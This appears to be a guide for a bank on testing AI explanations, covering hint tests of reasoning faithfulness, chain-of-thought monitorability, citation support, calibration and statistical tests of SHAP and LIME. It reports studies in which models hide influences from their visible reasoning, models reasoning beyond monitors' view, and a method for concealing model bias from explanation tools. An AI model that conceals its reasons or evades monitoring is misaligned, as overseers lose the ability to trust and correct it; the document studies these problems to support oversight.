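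*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) used a more direct test. Small open models chose among several candidates, such as films, and explained why they had ruled one out. For example, if the reason was that a film's description didn't mention when the director died, Rastogi added a sentence with a date and asked again. In one set of trials, this moved the choice towards that film clearly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did, but two other sets didn't confirm the effect. About 32% of the claims that a specific fact was missing were false, because the description already included it.

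These models are far weaker than the best current ones, but the bank can use the same method. If its chatbot's stated reason for advising against a savings account is that the description doesn't mention a withdrawal limit, a tester can add the limit and see whether the advice changes. The test also needs a comparison in which the tester adds an irrelevant sentence instead, because any edit may change the advice.

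The bank should run such tests on its own chatbot, using its customers' questions. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task, so a good result for another model or task doesn't show that the bank's chatbot explains its answers faithfully.

### The hint test

The usual test of visible reasoning is to plant an influence and see whether the reasoning admits it:

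1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that an expert prefers option C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

If the hint changes 100 answers and is acknowledged in the reasoning for 60 of them, the rate is 60%. The rate excludes answers the hint didn't change, because there was no influence to acknowledge.

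Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example they gave the model was "A". Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on 13 reasoning tasks, while the models' explanations gave other reasons for the wrong answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

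Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 70% of these. Individual models ranged from 40% to 90%, with no clear relationship to size. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| Hint | Share of changed answers in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
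| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 36% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 54% |
| Hidden data about the question contains the answer | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79% |

A bank should worry about the top two hints in particular, because customers routinely write things like "your colleague told me there was no fee".

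The two studies do not show that reasoning became much more honest between 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek-R1 is in both and scored 75% in Young's, nearly double its earlier result. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The overall rate also depends on how the cases are classified, rising from 70% to 83% when Young used a different procedure on the same 10,276 cases.

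Some of the changed answers may also have had nothing to do with the hint. On a question with four options, a model that switches to another option at random will choose the hinted one a third of the time. To reduce this problem, *CRoS* (2026) includes only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and always hints at a wrong answer. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

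Young also ran a rough keyword search, which found signs of the hint in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. The difference may have a simpler cause, since the prompt told the models to select exactly one option and a short answer leaves little room to mention the hint. Either way, customers who see only the final answer, as is often the case, usually won't learn about the hint.

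The bank could run its own version of this test on a copy of the chatbot. It would take 200 questions about fees that the chatbot answers correctly and add to each a false remark that another adviser quoted a fee of 2%. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 answers change to 2% and 10 of those mention the adviser. The acknowledgement rate is 25%, but the 40 changed answers are the more urgent problem, because a chatbot that repeats whatever fee the question mentions isn't fit to quote fees.

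Even a good result has limits because, as Mayne and colleagues note, stronger models are swayed by planted cues less often, which leaves fewer cases to measure. They also quote Anthropic's admission, in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 documentation, that it had no viable dedicated evaluations of whether reasoning is faithful.

### How far to rely on visible reasoning

A model's reasoning can be useful even if it leaves out some of what influenced the answer, because an observer may still be able to spot a problem in it. Researchers call this *monitorability*, a weaker property than completeness. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, monitoring a model's reasoning worked substantially better than monitoring only its actions and final output.

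The outlook has since worsened. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Better initial training tends to improve models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and later stages of training can increase their control over what the reasoning contains. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

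The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, sees the same trend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that oversight depends on are weakening, some of them faster than AISI expected. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

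A question about a repayment fee is far easier than those problems, so a current model could answer it without writing out any relevant reasoning. An error or improper consideration in the visible reasoning is still good evidence of a problem, but reasoning that looks clean is much weaker evidence that there is no problem.

Developers may be able to partly reverse declines in how well a model's reasoning can be monitored. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. It helped with three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models without that problem. This is promising, but reasoning can be informative about an answer and still omit one of its causes.

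For now, a bank whose oversight depends on reading a model's reasoning should at least have a contract that requires the provider to report when the model starts to reason less in visible text. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers thought Astra reasoned less in visible text, and that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

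### Sources and whether they support the answer

Users particularly want sources. When Smith and colleagues asked people what would be most useful alongside a chatbot's answer to a simple factual question, 72% of end-users put sources in their top three, compared with 55% of policymakers and 48% of builders. One focus group participant wanted sources in order to check that the information was accurate.

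That is a sensible reason, and it holds even if the source didn't cause the answer. The chatbot may have learned about early repayment fees in training and attached the loan terms afterwards. If the terms do set a fee of 1%, the customer has what he needs. But an auditor who wants to know why the chatbot gives wrong answers needs to know which documents it used.

The bank needs two figures to measure how well citations support a chatbot's claims. Suppose an answer makes ten factual claims, eight of them have a citation, and seven of those citations support the claim. Then 88% of the citations support their claims, but only 70% of the claims have a supporting citation. A chatbot can raise the first figure by citing less, so the bank should set a target for both.

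*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) checked four early AI search tools this way. About 75% of the citations supported their sentence, but only 52% of the sentences were fully supported by their citations. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess about 3,000 answers that four popular assistants gave to questions about the news, and found serious sourcing problems in 31% of them.

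Providers have since replaced these models, and a chatbot that draws on 40 of the bank's own documents has an easier task than one that searches the web, so neither figure predicts how well the bank's chatbot will do. The figures do show that a linked source may not support the claim, so the bank has to check a sample of its chatbot's answers. It could require that at least 98% of citations support the claim and that every statement about a fee or deadline has a citation (these targets are invented). The link should lead to the relevant paragraph, because few customers will search a 30-page contract.

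### Stated confidence

When a chatbot writes "I'm 90% sure", it generates the 90% as text, like the rest of its answer, and may not have calculated it. The bank can check how often answers given with 90% confidence are correct, just as it checks predicted default rates against actual ones.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) asked models to state their confidence in answers to extremely hard questions. The models in the original comparison got fewer than one in seven right, and their stated confidence was typically off by more than 70 percentage points. These results exaggerate the problem for everyday use, because the exam included only questions that leading models had failed. Newer models also answer many more of them correctly. Still, the results suggest that confidence may not fall when questions get harder, which is when a customer most needs it to.

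The bank should therefore measure confidence on the questions its customers ask, and separately on the difficult ones. Otherwise a good average could hide a large error for customers with unusual contracts, as it did for borderline loan applicants.

A single percentage is also ambiguous when an answer contains several claims, because the chatbot might be right about the fee and wrong about the deadline. Until the percentages prove accurate for each type of question, it is safer to hide them from users and use them to decide when staff should take over.

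### Looking inside the model

Experts can sometimes compare a model's explanation with the calculations that produced its answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how groups of internal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed to its output, and tested this account by suppressing some of those features. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out that the last digit had to be 5. But when asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used.

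No reader could have detected this from the text, so such work is valuable to developers and auditors. It takes fewer resources to train a *probe*, a small program that checks the model's internal values for signs of one particular thing, such as an unsafe response. Bakker and Anwar used both probes and readers of the reasoning text, and their training improved the results of both.

Neither technique would help the bank's customer. Anthropic's method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and tracing a prompt of a few dozen words could take an expert hours. The resulting diagram of internal features means little to non-experts. Herrewijnen and colleagues also conclude that this kind of analysis is too complex for people without advanced expertise. If the bank rents its language model through a programming interface, it may not be able to use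 this kind of analysis, because it has no access to the model's internals.

Herrewijnen and colleagues see promise in using a language model to translate technical explanations into plain English, but warn that it can leave things out or invent causes. They recommend restricting the model to a fixed structure and verifying what it writes. The bank could apply this to its refusal letters. The scoring software would supply the main reasons, the language model would only put them into sentences, and a separate check would confirm that every reason and number in the letter matches the software's output.

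### What the bank can promise

| Audience | What the bank can promise | What it should not promise without testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot customer | Links to passages he can check, and a person to ask | That the stated reason caused the answer |
| Rejected applicant | Reasons calculated from the credit model | That the chatbot can tell him why he was refused |
| Credit officer with an AI assistant | A page reference for every fact in a summary of the file | That the assistant's reasoning shows everything that influenced it |
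| Public | Measured error rates and the share of claims with good sources | That the chatbot "explains its decisions" |
| Auditor | The full input, retrieved documents, output and model version, plus any reasoning the provider supplies | That the reasoning is a complete record |

The applicant needs special protection because, if he asks the chatbot why the bank refused him, it can easily write a convincing paragraph about debt and missed payments without access to his score. The bank should block such answers and direct him to his refusal letter.

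An assistant's explanation is most useful to the officer as an argument she can check. A statement such as "His income rose by 12% this year (payslips, page 3)" is useful regardless of what made the model write it. But Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research showing that people often find a model's explanations persuasive even when its answer is wrong, so explanations need to include page references and officers need to look them up.

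The auditor may be unable to reproduce a chatbot's answer, because the same input can produce different text. She can run the same input 20 times and report how often the answer gives the fee as 1%. She should also be careful with explanations that the bank has filed as evidence. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) warns that explanations with no connection to the decision become a "fabricated paper trail".

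Small differences in wording change what the bank is promising. "I based this answer on section 4 of your loan terms" is a claim about what happened inside the model, and the bank would have to test whether it is true. "See section 4 of your loan terms" refers the customer to a passage he can check himself.

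## Testing explanations statistically

The bank can calculate the reasons for its credit scores with SHAP, which for tree models gives the exact contribution of each input to the score. The reasons can still be wrong, for instance if the software computes them from an old version of the model, and officers may infer more from them than they support. The bank should therefore run four tests before anyone relies on the reasons. The tests check whether the reasons depend on the model, whether they match its behaviour, whether similar applicants get similar reasons, and whether these three properties still hold when the model is wrong or an application is unusual.

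Running the tests in this order saves work, because an early failure makes the later tests pointless. A program that gives every applicant "debt" as the main reason is perfectly stable, so starting with stability would be a mistake.

### Sanity checks

A sanity check damages the model on purpose to see whether the explanations change. For the credit model, it could work like this:

1. Shuffle the outcomes in the training data, so that each loan gets the outcome ("repaid" or "defaulted") of a randomly chosen loan.
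2. Train a second model on the shuffled data with the same settings.
3. Explain the same 200 applications with both models.
4. For each application, rank the 20 features from the one that lowered the score most to the one that raised it most, and compare the two rankings.

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. ρ is 1 if the two rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

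The bank also needs a baseline, so it should train two models on different samples of the correctly labelled loans and compare their explanations in the same way. If similarity averages 0.85 between these two models but 0.05 between a correctly trained model and one trained on shuffled labels (invented figures), the explanations clearly depend on what the model learned. If both averages are about 0.8, they don't. The bank should repeat the check with perhaps 20 different shuffles, because 200 explanations from one model trained on shuffled labels all share that model's quirks.

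The idea comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which tested methods that explain image classifiers with heat maps. One test used networks trained on shuffled labels, and the other replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. The heat maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed when the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without having learned anything. Simple gradient maps, which show how sensitive the network's output is to each pixel, did change.

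*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which describes a new way to explain image models, gives an example of a passed check. When the researchers randomised part of a model that identifies bird species, the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 1.5%, and the rank correlation between the explanations from before and after was zero.

Later work has made the check look less decisive. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that the result depends on the task. If a picture shows a single digit on a blank background, a sensible heat map may highlight the digit even for an untrained network. When they used pictures with two objects, only one of which mattered, guided backpropagation then passed, as did the simple gradient method. So a method can fail because of the task, and on a better task the check may be too easy to tell methods apart.

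Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that random noise used as an explanation gets an excellent result, because the check rewards explanations that change when a model's layers are randomised and noise is different every time. Randomising only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact, and if those ignore part of a picture, an accurate explanation should ignore that part both before and after the randomisation. Guided backpropagation did poorly on this check but beat several gradient methods when the researchers hid parts of the picture and measured the model's response. They conclude that the check is unsuitable for ranking explanation methods.

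The bank should therefore treat it as pass or fail. It will mostly catch software mistakes, such as a vendor's product that picks reasons from a fixed list. It won't catch reversed signs, because explanations with flipped signs change just as much as correct ones when the model changes. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, encountered reversed signs in the standard LIME software. For some models, it stores two copies of its results, one with every sign flipped, and the obvious copy to read is the wrong one.

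### Fidelity

To test fidelity, the bank turns each explanation into a prediction about the model and checks whether the prediction is correct. In the simplest version, a test of direction already planned for the officers' screen, the bank replaces the main reason with a typical value and checks whether the score rises. A SHAP share doesn't strictly imply that it will, as the heart disease example showed, but officers and applicants will read the share that way, so it is useful to know how often they would be right.

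*Infidelity* also measures the size of the error. It is the average of (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² over many small changes I to the application x, where f is the model's score and φ is the explanation's estimate of each feature's effect per unit. Suppose the explanation estimates that the score falls 3 points for each percent of income that goes to debt payments. If the bank lowers that figure in the application by 5 percentage points, the score should rise by 15. If it actually rises by 18, the squared error is 9.

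Selbæk and Hammer propose a broader test that rebuilds the model from its explanations. For each feature, they average the shares that many people received into a curve. They then add up the curves for all features and check how well the sum predicts the model's output for new people. The measure is R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − f̄)², where f is the model's output, g is the rebuilt prediction and f̄ is the model's average output. A perfect copy scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

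Across 13 real datasets, SHAP reached an R² of 0.80 and LIME 0.54. Scrambling SHAP's curves, so that each feature value got the effect of a different value, lowered its R² to −0.42. LIME scored low partly because it tended to understate effects, and rescaling its curves raised its R² to 0.76. A model that relies on many combinations of features will also get a low R², even if every individual explanation is accurate, because separate curves can't express combinations.

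High fidelity is not evidence that the model is good. *How Good is your Explanation* (2020) measured fidelity for an image classifier while progressively randomising the classifier, and the scores hardly changed. An explanation of the bank's model can likewise be accurate even if the model is nonsense.

### Deleting inputs

Many fidelity tests remove features from the input and measure how the output changes. The bank can run two such tests, which can give opposite results. *Comprehensiveness* is the change in the output when the features named in the explanation are removed. *Sufficiency* measures how much of the original output is lost when only those features are kept.

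Take an invented applicant with a score of 485, where someone with typical values gets 560. He has a missed payment and an overdraft, and the model subtracts 40 points for having either or both. It subtracts another 35 for his debt. One explanation gives the missed payment as the main reason, and another gives the debt:

| Main reason given | Score if that problem is removed | Score if only that problem is kept |
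|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 485 (the overdraft still costs 40 points) | 520 |
| Debt | 520 | 525 |

Removing the debt changes the score and removing the missed payment doesn't, so the debt ranks higher on comprehensiveness. But the missed payment alone brings the score closer to 485 than the debt alone does, so it ranks higher on sufficiency. Comprehensiveness suits a letter that tells applicants what to fix, while sufficiency suits an officer who wants to know which problem does the most damage by itself.

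A bigger difficulty is that a test cannot simply delete a feature from a loan application. The model requires 20 values, so the test has to replace the removed value with another. If it sets the monthly mortgage payment to zero but leaves a €300,000 mortgage in the file, it creates an applicant unlike any in the training data. A large change in the score could then mean that the payment was important, or only that the application had become unrealistic.

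The test could instead take the new value from real applicants who are otherwise similar. But people with the same mortgage mostly have similar payments, so the score would barely change and an important feature could look unimportant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the same dispute about SHAP's artificial applicants. Some researchers accept them because replacing features independently isolates each feature's effect on the model. The two approaches agree only when features are independent, which is rare in loan data.

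Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019 called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It takes the features that an explanation method ranks highest, removes them from all the data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the features are removed from both the training and test data, the new model is tested on the same kind of input it was trained on.

ROAR's weakness is that it measures the accuracy of a new model, not the one being explained. Suppose the bank's model uses debt payments but not total debt, though the two contain nearly the same information. Without debt payments, the new model will use total debt and stay almost as accurate, so debt payments will look as if they hardly mattered. The result is informative about the data but can be wrong about the model used to refuse the applicant. ROAR is also slow. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which uses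 ROAR on data in tables, ranks LIME's features from only 500 training examples because LIME has to fit a separate formula for each example. A single ranking for the whole dataset also can't show whether the reasons in one person's letter are right.

For the bank, the direction test with realistic changes is the better main test. It should lower debt to a level found among people with that income, and change related features too.

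### Stability

The bank has already set a target for stability: nearly identical applicants with scores within five points of each other should get the same two main reasons at least 90% of the time. To see how large the differences are, it can use a formula from Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, who compared eight versions of SHAP on data about credit, fraud and other risks:

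instability = ‖φ(x + ε) − φ(x)‖ / (|f(x + ε) − f(x)| + δ)

Here ε is a small change to the application. The numerator is the length of the change in the explanation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each share. The constant δ prevents division by zero.

Suppose a tiny change in income moves debt's share of the score from −35 to −27 and the missed payment's share from −40 to −46. The length of this change in the explanation is √(8² + 6²) = 10, and the score rises by 2. With δ = 1, the instability is 10 / (2 + 1), or about 3.3. Another applicant's score jumps by 40 points after an equally small change in income, and the whole jump appears in debt's share. The instability is then 40 / (40 + 1), or about 1. The first result suggests that the explanation is unstable. The second suggests that the instability comes from the model, because an accurate explanation has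 to change when the score does.

Without the division, the second applicant's explanation would look four times as unstable as the first's. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) warns against this kind of error, which confuses the weaknesses of explanation methods with those of the model. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) adds that a stability result applies only to the method that produced it. If the bank reports that its "explanations are stable", it should say that it tested SHAP on this model.

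Stability tests miss any error that is the same for everyone. If the software reversed the sign of every share, similar applicants would still get similar reasons, but those reasons would be false.

### Errors and unfamiliar applications

Suppose the bank runs the direction test on 200 past borrowers, with a first target of at least 90% and the stricter 95% for the officers' screen to follow later. The explanation predicts the direction of the model's response in 188 cases, which is 94%. Because 200 borrowers are only a sample, the bank also calculates a 95% Wilson interval:

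(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.94, n is 200 and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 89.8% to 96.5%, so the true rate could be just below 90% and the bank hasn't shown that it meets its target.

It then separates the borrowers whom the model got wrong, meaning those who defaulted despite a score of 500 or more, or repaid despite a lower one:

| Group (invented figures) | Borrowers | Correct direction | Rate | 95% interval |
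|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model was right | 170 | 166 | 97.6% | 94.1–99.1% |
| Model was wrong | 30 | 22 | 73.3% | 55.6–85.8% |
| All | 200 | 188 | 94.0% | 89.8–96.5% |

The second row is the serious finding because two-thirds of the failures come from the 15% of borrowers for whom an officer should override the score. The average doesn't show this because the model is usually right.

Even 30 out of 30 in that row wouldn't have been enough, because the interval would still start at 88.6%. The bank needs at least 35 cases without a failure for the interval to start at 90% or higher. At least half of the sample should therefore be cases the model got badly wrong. The bank then has to report the two groups separately, because an average over both wouldn't describe ordinary applications.

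Looking at a few odd explanations can't replace this comparison. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who sees a strange explanation can't tell whether the explanation is faulty or the model is, as with the nurse's changes of address.

The bank should also repeat the test on unfamiliar applications, such as those from people whose credit history is entirely abroad. It can accept a low rate for those the system flags as unusual. Unflagged applications are the dangerous ones, because the reasons given for them look as convincing as anyone else's. If the system flags 90% of unfamiliar applications, the bank needs at least 350 to have 35 unflagged ones.

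### Thresholds, sample sizes and baselines

The target should depend on how much harm a wrong reason can do. If the bank refuses 300 people a month (an invented figure), a 90% target would allow 30 letters with a misleading main reason, which is hard to defend when applicants act on those reasons. For a tool that only helps developers look for faults, 90% may be enough.

Before anyone sees results, testers also need to decide how far to move a feature, what to do when the score doesn't change, and which confidence interval to use. Unchanged scores are common with boosted trees because their output changes in steps. The simpler textbook formula for the interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 90.7% to 97.3% for the same 188 cases, and the bank would have passed. That formula is unreliable for rates near 100%, but a team under pressure might choose it because it gives a pass.

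The bank passes if the whole interval is at or above the target and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is undecided and the bank needs more data. But it shouldn't add borrowers a few at a time until the result looks good. In this example one more match, 189 instead of 188, would have been enough to pass, so a bank that keeps checking has a good chance of passing by luck.

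It can avoid this by choosing the sample size in advance. To have a 90% chance of securing a target p₀ when the true rate is p₁, it needs roughly

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.28 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

If the target is for 90% of explanations to be right and 94% actually are, the bank needs a sample of about 500 borrowers. With 200, the explanations would fail the test slightly more than half the time, even though they meet the target. If 92% are right, the bank needs about 2,200.

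Each case has to be a different person. If the bank alters each of the 200 applications in ten ways and counts the results as 2,000 separate cases, the interval shrinks to between 92.9% and 95.0%, but the extra precision is false because results for the same person tend to be correlated. Selbæk and Hammer avoided the same mistake by reducing about 2,000 results to one average per dataset before comparing methods.

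A rate of 94% also means little without a baseline. Random guesses about the direction would be right about half the time, which is too easy to beat. A better baseline is to give every borrower the same reason. Lowering debt raises almost anyone's score, so "debt" might be right for 91% of the borrowers. If so, SHAP's 94% is only a small improvement, and the bank should check whether SHAP does better for people whose main problem is something other than debt.

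### Many tests at once

When a bank runs many tests, some results will look good or bad by chance. How the bank should handle this depends on how it uses the results.

If the explanations have to pass every test, the main risk is that the bank's good explanations will fail by chance. A bad explanation would have to pass all the tests by luck, so the individual tests don't need to be stricter. But good explanations with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests have only a 59% chance of passing all five. Using larger samples makes good explanations less likely to fail by chance.

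The more methods or settings the bank compares, the more likely it is that one will look better by chance. With 20 independent comparisons between equally good methods, there is a 64% chance that at least one difference will look significant at the usual 5% level. Selbæk and Hammer compared four methods in six pairs and used the *Holm correction* to account for this. The correction sorts the p-values, which measure how surprising each difference would be if the methods were equally good, from smallest to largest. The smallest has to be below 0.05 / 6, the next below 0.05 / 5, and so on until one fails. SHAP's lead over each of the other three methods was still significant after the correction.

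A less strict option for a broad search through dozens of differences is the *Benjamini–Hochberg* correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses it to compare explanation methods across image models of different sizes. Whichever correction the bank uses, it should confirm the winner on applications that weren't used to select it.

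### Is there a true explanation to compare with?

One objection to all these tests is that nobody knows the true explanation of a complex model's output, which is why we use methods such as SHAP. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for explanation methods, acknowledges that without a known true explanation, most metrics give only a rough idea of how methods compare.

Researchers can get around this by building cases where they do know the truth. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) does so for several kinds of data. On tables, LIME did worst, two gradient methods were nearly perfect, and a general-purpose version of SHAP was slightly behind them. On time series, such as sensor readings, LIME was among the best methods by one measure, but no method came close to the truth. A bank that chose LIME for its tables because of the time-series results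 would have picked the method that did worst on tables.

The bank can do the same with the copies of its model in which it planted faults for the auditor. In the copy that penalises applicants who are paid once a year, the explanations of their scores should include the pay pattern among the main reasons. If they do so for only 30 of 50 affected applicants, the method has missed a known effect in the other 20. A planted rule is probably easier to detect than the interacting effects that 500 trees learn by themselves, so failing this test is stronger evidence against the method than passing it is evidence in its favour.

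Even when the model is known, the main reason for a decision can still depend on the comparison group, as it did for the linear model. The bank has to decide what an explanation is supposed to tell people before any explanation can count as true.

### Why metrics disagree

The other objection is that the metrics contradict each other. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on automatic metrics for explanations and sorted them into 41 groups. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* cites LATEC, a 2024 benchmark that tested 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics, where conflicts between metrics made the rankings unreliable. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of SHAP and found that none was best on every metric. The versions that concentrated on a few features tended to be less stable.

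Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of this disagreement is legitimate. They prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each rank two explanations in the opposite order to the other two metrics. They attribute this to ambiguity in what an explanation claims. A list of reasons can mean "the score depends on these" or "these are enough to produce the score", and each metric tests one reading.

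They illustrate the consequences with a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal letters. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 units to an applicant's risk, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure, a form of SHAP, splits the 4 units equally, 2 to each factor, so a letter that gives two reasons names the late payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the combination would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either of the stated reasons. If the applicant's credit use was recorded wrongly, the letter gives him no hint to check it.

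Ranking reasons by what each correction would achieve fails when either of two problems is enough for a penalty, like the missed payment and the overdraft above, because correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of method open. A bank could use SHAP for the main list of reasons and add any single item whose correction would have reversed the refusal.

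Not all metrics deserve this charitable reading. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations on purpose and counted how often each metric gave the intact version a better score. Blind guessing would manage 50%:

| Metric | What it measures | Slightly noisy explanation | Scrambled explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether groups of features with large shares change the output more when replaced | 94.0% | 99.8% |
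| Rebuilding the model | R² of the rebuilt predictions | 93.2% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | Largest change in the explanation after a tiny change in the input | 95.7% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | Average squared error of the predicted changes | 75.7% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | How far the shares concentrate on a few features | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | How widely the shares are spread | 34.1% | 28.3% |

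Infidelity usually gave the scrambled explanation the better score. Scrambling keeps the effects at their original size but attaches them to the wrong values, and Selbæk and Hammer think infidelity responds mostly to size. Sparseness and complexity always gave the worse explanation the better score, because noise tends to inflate a few features, making an explanation look more focused. A short list of reasons is still easier to read, but the bank shouldn't treat its shortness as evidence that the reasons are true.

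The good result for max-sensitivity is less reassuring than it looks, because noise and scrambling both make an explanation jump around, which is what this metric detects. It would probably miss a smooth explanation with all its signs reversed. The test also somewhat favours Selbæk and Hammer's own metric, since they damaged the same curves that it uses. The failures are more convincing, and they fit earlier evidence. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) tested four metrics on a transparent model with known correct answers. According to Selbæk and Hammer, such work shows that several widely used metrics don't recover the right scores even on transparent models.

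The bank can repeat the experiment in an afternoon. It scrambles the shares in 200 real explanations, reverses the signs in another 200, and drops any metric that doesn't give both altered sets clearly lower scores than the originals.

### Hidden bias and what a passed test is worth

The example so far assumes that the bank is honest. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest provider can hide a model's bias from LIME and SHAP by making the model give unbiased outputs on the artificial cases that both methods use.

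The same trick defeats several of the tests in this section. A deletion test also uses artificial applicants, so the model would behave innocently there too, and the explanation would appear to match. The sanity check wouldn't detect the trick either, because the innocent part of the model is also trained, so its explanations change when the labels do.

An auditor has a better chance with real applications. She can search the logs for pairs of people who are almost identical except for their postcode. If their scores regularly differ by 30 points and the explanations give the postcode a share of zero, something is wrong. She could also expose the deception by rebuilding the model from its explanations and comparing the result with real applicants' scores. Curves without the postcode should predict those scores poorly. If she has the model's parameters, she can look for the postcode directly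 in the trees.

A passed test supports a specific conclusion. An auditor might write: "For version 7 of the model, in a random sample of 500 refusals from January to June, moving the main reason to a typical value raised the score in 470 cases (95% interval: 91.6% to 95.8%)." This is good evidence that the main reasons rarely mislead about whether a factor raised or lowered the score. The model could still discriminate, because a faithful explanation of a discriminatory score would also pass.

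The bank also can't rely on the result after it retrains the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) kept the explanation method fixed at SHAP, varied the model, and found that accurate models can disagree about which features matter. Version 8 may be as accurate as version 7 but give the same applicant a different main reason, so the bank has to run the tests again before it sends any letters based on version 8.

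## Testing explanations with people

An explanation can pass every statistical test and still confuse the people who read it. The bank could guard against this by requiring a significant proportion of suitable testers to confirm that its refusal letter is clear, but that requirement doesn't specify who is suitable, what the bank should ask them or how many have to say yes. The bank could meet it by showing the letter to eight colleagues and getting six to agree that it is clear.

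Many researchers don't test their explanations with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that a keyword search of 18,254 papers found only 128, or 0.7%, with any human evaluation. The search will have missed some papers that had one, but even if it missed nine in ten, more than 90% of all the papers would have none. The Lamarr Institute says that explanations for consumers need evaluation "with and by users", a minimal requirement that most of the field doesn't meet.

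### How realistic the test should be

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three grades of evaluation. The further a test moves from real use, the less it costs:

| Grade | What it involves | At the bank | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users do the real task, or part of it | 20 credit officers decide 40 closed loans each | High: skilled people's time and a careful design |
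| Human-grounded | Lay people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one | 100 people read a refusal letter and answer questions | Moderate: testers are easier to find and cheaper to pay |
| Functionally-grounded | A formal measure stands in for human judgement | Fidelity and stability tests | Low: no testers |

Doshi-Velez and Kim think evaluation without human subjects works best after human experiments have validated the measure it uses. For example, counting the reasons in a letter helps measure its clarity only if somebody has shown that people understand shorter lists better.

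For the refusal letter, the moderate test is nearly as good as the expensive one, because online volunteers, like real applicants, are lay people. The gap is larger for the officer's screen, because volunteers don't know what a normal level of debt looks like and don't have 15 more files waiting. The bank could let volunteers narrow five screen designs to two, but officers should test those two.

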